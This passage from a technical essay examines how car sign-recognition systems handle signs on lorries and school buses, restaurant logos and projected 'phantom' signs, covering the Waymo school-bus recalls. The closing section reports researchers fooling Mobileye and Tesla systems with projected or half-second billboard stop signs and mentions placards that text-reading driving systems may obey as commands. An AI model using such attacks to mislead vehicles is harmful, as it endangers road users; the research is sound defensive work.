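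Stein, Shachar and colleagues reject a "sign" on a parked lorry by checking its lane. The lane-departure function locates the lane markings, so the system can detect that the "sign" is in a parking lane. This works on a road with a marked parking lane, but is less useful on a street without markings or when a bus stops in the car's own lane.

The size calculation, which failed during overtaking, works well when the lorry is parked. It assumes that the object is stationary, which is now true, so it gives the disc's real width, 0.2 m. The small disc therefore fails the size check even if the software never detects the lorry. A full-size sign on the back of a bus would pass, and the software would have to detect the bus around it to tell that it is not a roadside sign.

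### Size and height

Once the software has measured the distance to the lorry, it can calculate the real size of anything on it. In the example, the disc's width is 8 × 30 / 1,200 = 0.2 m, about a third of the roadside sign's 0.6 m. This difference is large enough that a rough distance will do. If the distance were wrong by a quarter, the calculated width would still be between 0.15 and 0.25 m.

Knowing the standard size of signs is much less useful when the system doesn't know how far away the sign is. The 2011 patent uses the standard size to limit the search to circles whose size in pixels falls within a certain range. This reduces computing time but does not exclude a smaller disc seen from close up.

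Height can help when the apparent size is plausible. If the software mistakes a small, near disc for a larger, distant sign, it overestimates every dimension by the same factor, including the vertical distance from the camera. In the French overtaking example, the factor is 3.25. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above the road and the disc is at 1 m, 0.3 m below the camera. The software would place the disc 0.98 m below the camera, or about 0.3 m above the road. Few permanent signs are that low, so the software can reject it.

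If the operator mounts the disc half a metre higher, it is 0.2 m above the camera, but the software places it 0.65 m above the camera, or about 1.95 m above the road. Signs on posts are normally around that height, so whether the height check catches the disc depends on how high it is mounted.

The height estimate also becomes less accurate when the car pitches. A tilt of half a degree shifts the estimated height of a sign by about 0.8 m at a distance of 90 m, and by about 0.26 m at 30 m. A strict height limit would therefore reject real signs whenever the car braked or crossed a bump, unless the software corrected for pitch.

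Strict limits on height and size can exclude real signs even on a smooth road. Roadworks signs, for example, often stand on low frames. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* lists signs that are too low, too high, too big or too small among the conditions that can cause problems, but does not explain why. The system may reject signs outside an expected range, or such signs may simply be harder to detect.

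### Waiting until the car has passed the sign

According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, a speed limit appears when the camera has recognised the sign as meant for the car and the car has passed it. A limit supplied by the navigation system can appear without the car passing a sign. The manual also applies the passing rule to no-entry signs, which appear only at speeds of up to about 80 km/h. Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* has the same rule for speed limits, and Honda also describes its display as showing signs that the car has just passed.

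The rule also filters out discs on lorries that the car is following. If both vehicles drive at 80 km/h on a country road, the car never passes the disc, so the disc never counts, even if it is in view for 20 minutes and the software reads it correctly and confidently thousands of times. No other check is needed as long as the software judges correctly whether the car has passed the disc.

The moment when the car passes a sign is hard to judge because the sign has already left the camera's view. In the 1,280-pixel image used above, a sign 4 m to the side leaves the picture when it is still 7.5 m ahead. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 0.27 seconds. The software has to either predict the moment of passing from the last known distance or assume that a sign is behind the car once it disappears.

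Both methods can go wrong with a lorry. In the design of Stein and colleagues, the system makes its final decision on the type of sign when the track ends, which can happen because the sign has left the picture, tracking has failed or something has hidden the sign. If a system also took the end of a track as proof that the car had passed the sign, a motorcycle that pulled in behind the lorry and hid the disc could trigger the wrong limit. A system that predicts the moment of passing can fail if it mistakes the 8-pixel disc for a sign 90 m ahead, because it then expects to pass that point after 3.2 seconds, when the lorry is still in front. The cars that kept a hidden sign in memory until they reached its position could make the same error if they had misjudged that position.

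A car that overtakes a lorry satisfies the passing rule, because it passes the disc on the lorry just as it would pass a sign on a post. In the worked example, the car reaches the disc after 10.8 seconds. Passing a parked lorry also satisfies the rule. The rule therefore protects drivers mostly on roads where they stay behind lorries, and hardly at all on motorways. Mazda requires the camera to recognise the sign as meant for the car, but the manual does not say how the system decides this. As with Mobileye's product, a wrong limit stays on the display until the camera recognises a different one.

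Stop signs are an exception to the passing rule. Mazda displays them before the car passes them, at speeds of up to about 30 km/h. A system that responds to traffic lights must also do so before the car passes them, so it cannot use the passing rule to filter out lights mounted on vehicles.

### The truck that carried traffic lights

In 2021 a Tesla owner filmed what can happen when a system does not link an object to the vehicle carrying it. The Model 3 was travelling at about 80 mph (129 km/h) using Autopilot driver assistance. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* reported that the dashboard screen showed a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the back of the truck in front and over the car. The driver later posted a second clip showing three traffic lights on the truck. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in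 the middle of the road?* reported that they were switched off.

The screen also showed the truck carrying the lights, so the car had the information needed to check whether the lights overlapped the truck. The display did not use this information to remove them. The lights' movement suggests that the software treated each one as fixed to the road. A car at that speed would reach a fixed traffic light 40 m ahead in 1.1 seconds. The real lights stayed on the truck, so the camera would have detected them again and the software would have placed new ones ahead of the car. This is an inference from the video, since neither report includes an explanation from Tesla.

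The lights on the truck were real, so this case comes closest to a wrongly applied sign. Checking their size would probably not have helped, because they seem to have been ordinary traffic lights. Checking how fast they grew in the image would have exposed them at once, because they stayed at roughly the same distance from the car, while a fixed light would have grown quickly as the car approached.

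The case is better evidence than most owners' reports because the second clip shows the cause. It is still a single drive, and its AI Incident Database entry relies on the same posts and the Futurism article. Both articles describe only what appeared on the screen, and neither reports that the car braked. Jalopnik's writer speculated that stop signs on the truck might have made the car stop on the motorway.

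Tesla could have removed the false lights by ignoring every traffic light that overlaps a vehicle, but this would also have hidden some real ones, such as temporary signals mounted on a trailer at roadworks. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, an article that mentions the truck among similar errors, argues that it is safer for the cars to recognise too many lights and stop signs than too few. This is reasonable if the car only displays them, but a car that brakes for a false light at 129 km/h endangers the traffic behind it. How quickly a light grows in the image is a better test for signals than whether it overlaps a vehicle, because the car approaches a stationary trailer at full speed but not a moving truck.

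## Signs on vehicles that must be obeyed

A sign's overlap with a vehicle, its growth in the image and its size can show that it belongs to the vehicle, but not whether other drivers must obey it. An American school bus has one or more stop arms, which are red stop signs on hinges that swing out from its left side while children get on or off. A stop arm grows in the image at the same rate as the bus, just as a speed disc does with its lorry. A system that discarded every sign on a vehicle would also discard the stop arm, and the car would drive past the children.

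### What the law asks of drivers

The table compares four signs that bind other drivers with the French lorry disc, which does not.

| Sign | In force when | Who must obey | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop arm on a school bus, Texas | the bus has stopped and shows its signals | drivers in both directions on an undivided road | stop and stay stopped |
| 40 sign on a school bus, New South Wales | the bus's warning lights flash | drivers coming from behind | pass at 40 km/h or less |
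| Arrow on a works vehicle, Britain | the vehicle blocks a lane | drivers approaching it | pass on the side the arrow points to |
| Hand-held stop sign at a school crossing, Britain | the crossing patrol shows it | drivers approaching the crossing | stop and wait until the patrol lowers it |
| Speed disc on a lorry, France | always | the lorry's own driver | nothing, for anyone else |

The Australian sign has the most conditions. Under rule 24-3 of New South Wales' *Road Rules 2014*, the 40 km/h limit applies only while a driver is overtaking or passing the bus, whether the bus is stationary or moving. According to Wentworth Shire Council's *Bus flashing lights*, the lights start when the bus stops and its doors open, and continue for about 20 seconds after the doors close. A bus that moved off as soon as its doors closed and accelerated at 1 m/s² to 40 km/h would travel about 160 m with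 a valid speed limit on its back. A system that rejected every moving sign would therefore miss this limit. The limit also stops applying once the car has passed the bus, so a system that kept each limit until the next sign would show 40 for too long.

According to Transport for NSW's *Driving safely near school buses* (2024), many rural bus stops have no signs or shelters, so the bus itself may be the only warning. A map of bus stops would therefore not solve the problem.

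Works vehicles are also hard to map, because they often move along the road as the work progresses. A car that ignores the arrow on the back of one may drive into a closed lane. The driverless taxi company Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. California had already barred them from its freeways after several entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The article does not mention signs on works vehicles, so these cases are evidence that driverless cars have difficulty with closures, but not that they ignored such a sign.

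Under British law, a crossing patrol holding a sign has the power to stop traffic only if the patrol is wearing an approved uniform, so the sign alone is not enough.

### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's cars because of media reports that one had driven around a stopped school bus. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), gives an estimated fleet of 2,000 cars.

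Most of the recorded cases come from Austin, Texas, where cameras on the school buses film vehicles that pass illegally. In a letter that November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one video, described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

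The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the regulator emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused to suspend its service.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driving systems, all with the same defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

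Waymo told the regulator that the cause was a software release of 20 August, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. A better sign classifier would not have prevented this, because the car had responded correctly to the bus before the rule about priority vehicles overrode the rule to wait.

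The remedy was an update that stops the software from prioritizing the second rule over the duty to stay stopped. Waymo installed it in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall. The company reported no collisions.

The August software probably does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 24 November. Either Waymo received no citation for the others or some had a different cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August software cannot explain any that happened before its release.

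### After the update

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout only began that day and took 12 days, so the five violations don't prove that the fix had failed.

The later cases are harder to explain away because every car had the update by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January. That is five more in seven weeks or slightly longer, about half the earlier weekly rate. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the improvement per school day was smaller.

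The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, published its preliminary findings on the 12 January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). They describe an empty Waymo that approached the bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) and was the first vehicle to stop. The software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

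In this case, a person misjudged the bus's signals. The findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No" or why the software needed the assistant's input. Three of the other vehicles drove between the bus and the stopped Waymo and may have briefly blocked its view. The November remedy would not have helped, because it deals with a car that moves off to avoid blocking another vehicle. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

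Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that Waymo said it had met the district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This is one other hint that recognising the signals was part of the problem, though a company might also collect such data simply as a precaution.

Waymo says it handles school buses better than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, its safety chief noted that the district had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That figure means little unless we know how many buses human drivers and Waymo's cars each met. In human drivers' favour, a school police official said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. This comparison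 is unfair to Waymo, whose fleet meets thousands of school buses a week across the country, far more than any one driver. It is still relevant, because all the cars run the same software and a fault can recur anywhere in the fleet until the company corrects it.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. The query was still open on 20 November.

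### The stop sign on a shirt

In Arizona, Jason Carr filmed Waymo cars stopping for a sign with no legal force, a stop sign printed on his T-shirt. He stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian, so he repeated the test from the pavement. Mulach reports in *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* that the cars stopped in three of four further trials and drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. The results were less consistent at night, and Carscoops suggested that the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

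Both articles rely on Carr's own videos, and Waymo had not commented when Carscoops published its article. There were only four trials, and Carr could choose which clips to post. Neither article mentions a control test with a plain shirt in the same places. Hiding the sign partly serves as a control, since Carr was still there when the cars moved off. The videos make it likely that the printed sign affected the cars, but they do not establish how often it would.

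Carr thinks the cars may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, the shirt worked because the software accepts stop signs that people carry, as it needs to.

### The sign, its carrier and the local rule

A system that handles all these signs must know what carries each sign, what state the carrier is in, and which legal rule applies to that combination.

Software can tell a lorry's 40 disc from a school bus's 40 sign by identifying the type of vehicle carrying it, which requires more than locating the vehicle in the image. People carrying signs are harder to classify, because a road worker's only uniform may be a bright vest, which anyone can buy.

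Whether a sign on a vehicle applies can change from one second to the next. A folded stop arm lies flat against the side of the bus, where a driver waiting in a side road can see the sign face-on even though it does not apply. Flashing lights take longer to check than the arm. If a lamp flashes once a second and is dark half the time, a camera recording 25 frames a second captures about 12 successive frames with the lamp unlit. Three matching frames, enough to confirm an ordinary sign, could all fall within the dark phase, so the software has to detect the lamp as unlit for more than half a second before it can classify it as off.

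The car also has to remember the last instruction when something blocks its view. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden. Remembering a stop signal is sensible because the bus or officer is probably still there, but remembering a signal to go is riskier because the officer may have withdrawn it while out of sight.

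The local rule then determines what the car must do. An oncoming driver has to stop for the bus in Austin but can pass a flashing school bus in New South Wales at the normal speed limit. In Texas, drivers on a separate roadway across a median don't have to stop either. Satellite positioning can identify the state or country, but the car needs a map or its camera to tell whether the road is divided.

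Even if the car gets all three pieces right, it must also put the resulting duty ahead of its other goals, such as keeping traffic moving. Waymo's August software failed at this last step.

### When to stop if the evidence is uncertain

Let p be the probability that a sign is binding, C_stop the cost of a needless stop and C_pass the cost of wrongly driving past. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

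p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_pass)

If wrongly driving past is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the sign must be obeyed, exceeds about 0.1%. If it is only ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the first ratio seems closer beside a school bus. On a motorway, a sudden stop is itself dangerous, so the threshold should be higher.

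Needless stops still cause problems. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as the company confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). No sign was involved, but the case shows why Waymo had a rule about priority vehicles. Also, if a car stops for any printed stop sign, any passer-by can use one to block a street.

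Waymo told the regulator that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability offers real protection, but cameras and lasers can't detect a child through a bus. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car, causing minor injuries, although the company said the Waymo had braked from about 17 mph to under 6. A car that ignored the stop arm and passed at 35 mph would be much more dangerous. If it started braking 10 m before the child at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it would still hit the child at about 23 mph (37 km/h).

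A car that has stopped has already taken most of the risk of stopping, and waiting longer usually only causes delay. It should therefore need stronger evidence to move off than to stop. On 12 January, one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. If the software had also required the stop arms to be folded, and had detected that they were not, the car would have stayed where it was.

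## Logos and advertisements taken for traffic signs

Many companies give their logos the bold shapes and the red and white of traffic signs so that drivers notice them. A car that mistakes a logo for a sign makes a false detection. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) lists business signs, billboards, home-made yard-sale signs and number plates among the objects that sign detectors tend to mistake for traffic signs on US roads. The two best-known cases involve restaurants.

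### The ramen restaurant and the no-entry sign

The logo of Tenkaippin, a Japanese ramen chain, resembles a no-entry sign. Both are red discs with a white bar across the middle, though the logo's bar is slightly uneven. On 4 December 2017 the driver of an N-BOX, a small Honda, posted a photo of the car's no-entry icon and the logo that had apparently triggered it. On 12 September 2018 a second driver posted the same error from the driver's seat in front of a restaurant. SoraNews24, a news site that collected both posts, reports that the second car was stationary in the car park.

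The second driver had heard that some Hondas did this and had not believed it, so the second post roughly replicates the first. Two photos are too few to establish how often the error occurs. The logo is a much more likely cause than a real sign, because two drivers reported the same error nine months apart and the logo closely resembles a no-entry sign. A real sign remains possible, since a restaurant car park may have one at its exit and its icon could still be on the display a moment later.

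The SoraNews24 article contains no comment from Honda, but there is a general warning in Honda's *標識認識機能*, the sign-recognition page of the Japanese manual for the 2023 Fit. The car may display a sign where there is none if something nearby, such as a shop sign, banner or electronic board, resembles a real sign in colour, shape or symbol. The Tenkaippin logo fits this description, though the page doesn't name it. According to Honda's *標識認識機能について*, the 2025 Freed also displays no-entry signs. It is unclear from either page whether newer Hondas still confuse the logo with the sign, but anyone with the car could quickly check at a restaurant.

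The error does little harm in these cars because the function only informs the driver. In the Fit, the function recognises no-entry signs at up to about 60 km/h, and the icon disappears once the car has passed the sign without entering. A false speed limit would stay on the display for a few hundred metres to well over a kilometre. In the Freed, the icon flashes for five seconds when the car enters a no-entry area, so a customer turning into the restaurant might see it flash if the software had placed the "sign" at the entrance.

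### The Burger King sign

In 2020 a Tesla on Autopilot slowed down after mistaking a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. The driver filmed the incident, and Burger King used it in an advertisement. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no injury or damage. The entry's text is AI-generated and inconsistent about whether the car stopped. The summary describes a stop, but the explanation mentions only a temporary slowdown. Traffic behind might not notice a brief slowdown, but a stop in a moving lane could cause a collision.

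The driver's video is evidence of what one car did on one occasion. Burger King's advertisement reuses that event, so it adds no second observation, and the company had a commercial reason to make the link between logo and braking look as clear as possible. An edited clip can also leave out the seconds before and after, which might show a real stop sign or the driver braking. The uncut recording would help in judging the cause if it showed both the stop-sign icon on the car's screen and the road around the restaurant.

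Even with these doubts, this is the more serious of the two cases, because the car changed its speed.

### Why motion does not expose a logo

A logo on a wall or pole is as stationary as a real sign, so none of the motion checks that reject discs on lorries will reject it. Waiting to accept a sign until the car has passed it does not help either, because the car also drives past a restaurant's logo.

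The size calculation for parked lorries still works, because the logo is fixed too. With the car's speed v and the time to contact T, the real width is

D = w × v × T / f

where w is the width in the image and f the focal length, both in pixels. Suppose a restaurant sign 3 m across stands 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. With the 1,200-pixel lens of the earlier examples, it appears 24 pixels wide, as does a 0.75 m stop sign 37.5 m away. One second later, the restaurant sign is 27 pixels wide and the stop sign 43. The formula then gives the correct widths of 3 m and 0.75 m, and the software can reject the first as far too large.

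If the stop sign is real, a car that brakes at once has to slow at 3.7 m/s² to stop within 37.5 m. If it waits a second first, it needs 6.7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A cautious system would therefore start to slow at once and release the brakes if the sign turned out to be too big to be real. The driver would notice a brief, unexplained slowdown, which fits one of the two descriptions in the OECD entry. There is no evidence, however, that Tesla's software worked this way.

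The size check fails if the logo is as big as a traffic sign, as many boards beside shop doors are. It also needs the car to be moving. In the Tenkaippin car park, the image of the logo did not grow, so the software could have estimated its size only from measurements taken on the way in or from another sensor. Honda (2018) describes a camera that identifies an object's type and size and a radar that measures its position and speed. It does not explain whether sign recognition used either measurement to reject objects of the wrong size.

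### Height and position

Height is a weak check until the software knows the distance. Suppose the 3 m restaurant sign is 10 m above the road and the camera is at 1.3 m. If the software assumes the sign is a 0.75 m stop sign, it underestimates both the distance and the sign's height above the camera by a factor of four, and places the sign about 3.5 m above the road. That is high for a sign on a post but possible, especially on a slope. With the correct distance, the software calculates a height of 10 m and can reject the sign on height as well as size.

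*Negative Image for Sign Placement Detection* (Dannenbring, 2016; US patent 9,530,313), a patent owned by the map company HERE, describes software that can discard a sign if it is too far from the road or does not face the traffic. A sign for drivers should be nearly perpendicular to the road, and the patent gives 40 to 140 degrees as an example of an acceptable range. A logo mounted flat on a building beside the road fails this angle check because it is parallel to the road. Shops also use boards that project from the wall so that drivers can read them, and these pass the check.

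The software has to measure this angle relative to the road rather than the car. A car pulling into a parking space in front of a restaurant faces the wall directly, so a logo on the wall looks like a sign facing traffic. The car park may not be on the map, in which case the software has no road to measure from.

The patent also mentions that lidar or a similar sensor can use retroreflective paint to distinguish signs from other objects. An ordinary painted or plastic logo would return much less of the laser's light. A car that relies on a camera alone cannot make this check in daylight.

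### Training on look-alikes

A more direct remedy is to train the classifier to reject the logo. Engineers run the current model on long recordings of ordinary streets and collect the objects it mistakes for signs. They label these images "no sign", add them to the training set and retrain the model. The new model makes different mistakes, so they repeat the process.

These images are rare compared with the millions of patches of sky, road and wall that any model rejects easily, so training has to give them extra weight. In the detector of Wilson and colleagues, the penalty for each training example is

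loss = −(1 − p)^Γ × log(p), with Γ = e^(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "no sign", and p is 0.99 for a patch of sky and 0.1 for a logo that the model takes for a no-entry sign. The plain penalty, −log(p), is about 230 times as large for the logo as for the sky. The formula above makes it about 18,500 times as large, so a few logos can influence the model even among a very large number of easy patches. Wilson and colleagues introduced the formula to cope with rare types of sign, but it has the same effect on rare look-alikes.

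The extra weight also amplifies labelling errors. Wilson and colleagues note that their data may lack labels for some signs. If an annotator overlooks a real no-entry sign, training treats it as "no sign". A good model gives that label a low probability p, so the penalty is large and training pushes the model towards ignoring real signs.

Even a model trained on perfect labels needs enough pixels to distinguish the logo from the sign. If the stroke in the logo deviates from a straight bar by 5% of the disc's width, that is about one pixel when the disc is 24 pixels wide and five pixels when it is 100 pixels wide. The software could therefore give close views more weight than distant ones. With the same lens, however, a 0.6 m disc is 100 pixels wide when it is only 7 m away, which is late for a warning.

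A model trained to reject anything slightly unusual may also reject real signs of a new design. Honda advertised, as a new feature, support for Japanese stop signs that also carry the word "STOP", and according to the Fit manual, the car does not display newly designed signs. Training on look-alikes also works only for logos in the training set. A model trained on images of Japanese streets may have had no examples of a Burger King sign on an American pole.

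### Maps of known false detections

In a patent, Dannenbring proposes a map of the places where cars detect signs that do not exist or that belong to another road. The patent deals mostly with signs on other roads, such as exit ramps, but it also covers objects like trees and buildings that the software mistakes for signs.

The database lists each stretch of road with the coordinates of its known false detections. Depending on the design, a technician checks the images, several members of the public vote on the same image, or software looks for signs with an implausible distance, angle or value. For crossroads, the patent also describes automatically marking the signs on one street as false detections for the other. This does not work for logos, because they are not signs for either street. Voting should work well for logos, since most people can tell a restaurant logo from a no-entry sign.

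The car needs only the entries for the roads ahead of it. The software draws a box around each stored point and treats any detection inside it as suspect. It can ignore the detection, re-examine it with a slower, more thorough program, or warn that it may be false. Each entry can also have a confidence value, so the software could ignore detections at high-confidence entries and re-examine those at doubtful ones.

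Wilson and colleagues estimate how far ahead and to the side of the camera a sign stands, then use the camera's position and compass heading to convert this into map coordinates. A two-degree error in the heading moves an object 50 m away by 1.7 m, and satellite positioning can add several metres more. The box has to be large enough to allow for these errors, but a large box at a restaurant entrance may also contain a real no-entry sign. Storing the type and size of the false sign would reduce this risk, because the software could then still accept a real stop sign inside the box.

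Someone has to find each false detection before it can be added to the map, so the first cars to pass a new restaurant are not protected. A map company could protect cars sooner by marking every branch of a chain once it has confirmed the error at one, since its database usually includes restaurants already. Stored locations are of little use for digital billboards, whose content changes. HERE had worked out the method by October 2014, when it filed the patent application, but the patent is not evidence that any car uses it.

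### Weighing the camera against the map

Where neither map lists a sign, the software has to decide how much to rely on the camera. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of places with no no-entry sign on the map actually have one, that the camera detects 95% of real signs, and that look-alikes trigger a false detection at 2% of places without a sign.

Out of 10,000 such places, 100 have a real sign, and the camera reports 95 of them. It also wrongly reports a sign at 198 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 293 reports are right, or 32%, although it gives the correct answer at almost 98% of all places. If training on look-alikes cuts false reports to 0.1% of the places without a sign, about 10 remain, and 91% of the reports are right. That share would still be 89% if the training also made the camera report only 80% of real signs instead of 95%. The false-report rate matters so much because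 most places have no sign.

More frames do not raise the 32% probability, because the same logo triggers the detector repeatedly. Software that treated a second matching frame as independent evidence would wrongly raise it to 96%.

Whether a 32% probability is enough to act on depends on what the car does in response. The rule for stopping at an uncertain sign applies here too. If missing a real no-entry sign is 20 times as harmful as showing a false icon, the car should show the icon whenever the probability exceeds about 5%. An occasional false icon outside a ramen restaurant is therefore acceptable. Braking hard on a busy road would need much stronger evidence.

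Missing a real sign could well be more than 20 times as harmful as mistaking a logo for one. *交通標識認識システムの普及促進*, a presentation by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), promotes recognition of no-entry signs as a measure against wrong-way driving. Some models sound an alarm when the car passes such a sign, and Japan's public safety ratings have included information on sign recognition since the 2024 financial year. If a manufacturer removed no-entry signs from the function, its cars would no longer make the Tenkaippin error, but drivers would lose this protection.

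A car could instead trust the map more. The table shows the share of the camera's reports that are correct for three assumed probabilities of an unmapped sign, again assuming the camera reports 95% of real signs.

| Chance of an unmapped sign | False reports at 2% of other places | False reports at 0.1% of other places |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (map assumed nearly perfect) | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 32% | 91% |
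| 10% (roadworks reported nearby) | 84% | 99% |

If the software required a probability of 50%, it would reject a new no-entry sign in the first row, even with the better camera. It would reject the sign every time a car passed until somebody updated the map, and drivers need the camera most for new and temporary signs. One of Dannenbring's statistical checks has the same weakness. It treats a speed limit as false if it differs from earlier values for that road by more than a threshold, for example 50 km/h. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, this check would discard a genuine 60 km/h sign at roadworks.

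The last row suggests that it is better to vary the trust in the map with its age and with reports of roadworks. A map of false detections also avoids most of the drawback, because it changes the calculation only at the places it lists. If a restaurant's logo triggers the camera 95% of the time, as often as a real sign would, a detection there provides no evidence either way, and the probability of a real sign stays at 1%. The camera's detection of a new sign in the next street still counts in full.

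This assumes the map is independent of the camera. JARTIC and Zenrin's *交通規制情報のデータ精度向上等に関する調査研究* (2021), a Japanese study, examined how to collect signs with smartphones and in-car cameras and compare them with the traffic rules on file with the police. The comparison is an important safeguard because image recognition can put its own errors into the map. If a Tenkaippin logo were recorded as a no-entry sign, and the software treated such entries as right 95% of the time, the next car to report the sign would raise the calculated probability that it was real to 99.9%.

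## False signs on screens, walls and placards

A false sign shown on a video screen or by a projector can disappear before the next car arrives, whereas a restaurant logo stays on its wall and a map can record it once a few cars have misread it. The projected or displayed image can also be an exact picture of a real sign, so its appearance gives the classifier no reason to reject it. Researchers call such an image a phantom if a driving system mistakes it for a physical object. Placards pose a newer problem, because some experimental driving systems can read whole sentences and may treat a printed instruction as a command.

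### A stop sign that lasts half a second

The best-known experiments with phantoms come from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *MobilBye*, an early study, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs in front of a Renault fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display. The device warns the driver but cannot brake or steer. It accepted the projected signs as real, even when they appeared for only a tenth of a second. In a later test on a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, a drone carried the projector and the display showed 90.

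In the tests, the device rejected speed signs with the wrong outline, such as triangles and stars, but colour made no difference. It would probably have treated the Spanish speed plate with its black rim like any other speed sign. It also accepted a few limits that do not exist, and displayed an 88 as 80 and a 180 as 110. A classifier does this when it picks the closest available label instead of rejecting the sign. However, only six of 21 unusual numbers produced a reading.

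In *Phantom of the ADAS* (ADAS means advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) then tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer by itself. On a closed road, with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h), the car drove towards a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It detected a person and slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h). Some press reports say that it stopped, but the team reported only the drop in speed. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* adds that projected lane markings made the car steer towards the oncoming lane.

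To find out how briefly a sign can appear and still be detected, the team played video clips of a stop sign on a screen just in front of the Tesla. The clips ran at 24 frames a second, and the sign lasted one frame in the first clip, two in the next, and so on up to 24. The car detected every sign that lasted at least ten frames, or about 0.42 seconds. If the team played each clip once, the car detected all 120 of these showings, which is reasonably strong evidence that it can detect a large sign directly ahead when the sign appears for that long.

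The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted. Nassi and colleagues give the same figure for the Tesla on their project page, which conflicts with the 0.42 seconds. The longer figure is a more reliable estimate of the time that works every time, because it comes with a description of how it was measured.

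For the billboard test, the team inserted a stop sign into an ordinary video advertisement for half a second and played it on a television. A Tesla with the newer HW 3 computer, driving on Autopilot along a closed campus road, approached the screen and stopped in the middle of the road. The team describes only one successful run, with the screen in the road rather than beside it. The test shows that a Tesla of that generation could make the error, but it doesn't measure how often a real billboard would cause it.

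The researchers kept both companies informed from May to October 2019. They reported that Mobileye saw no flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and this was "good enough". That position is defensible for a device that only informs the driver. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration. Some of the early work had used a stop-sign function that was still experimental, and the team left that demonstration out of its first paper. The researchers insisted that the change had not affected the car's steering or its braking for the pedestrian.

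In October 2020, after the billboard test, Tesla told the team that Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. Even an attentive driver needs a moment to override a car that brakes for no visible reason, and the driver behind has no warning.

These results are about six years old. Tesla's newer HW 3 computer was tested as well as the older HW 2.5, and the car with HW 3 still reacted to phantoms. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on later Tesla hardware or Mobileye's current products, so it is unclear how today's cars would react. The nearest later evidence is the parked-car test by Wang and colleagues, in which three of four cars kept a physical sign in memory after one to three seconds, so a short view may still be enough.

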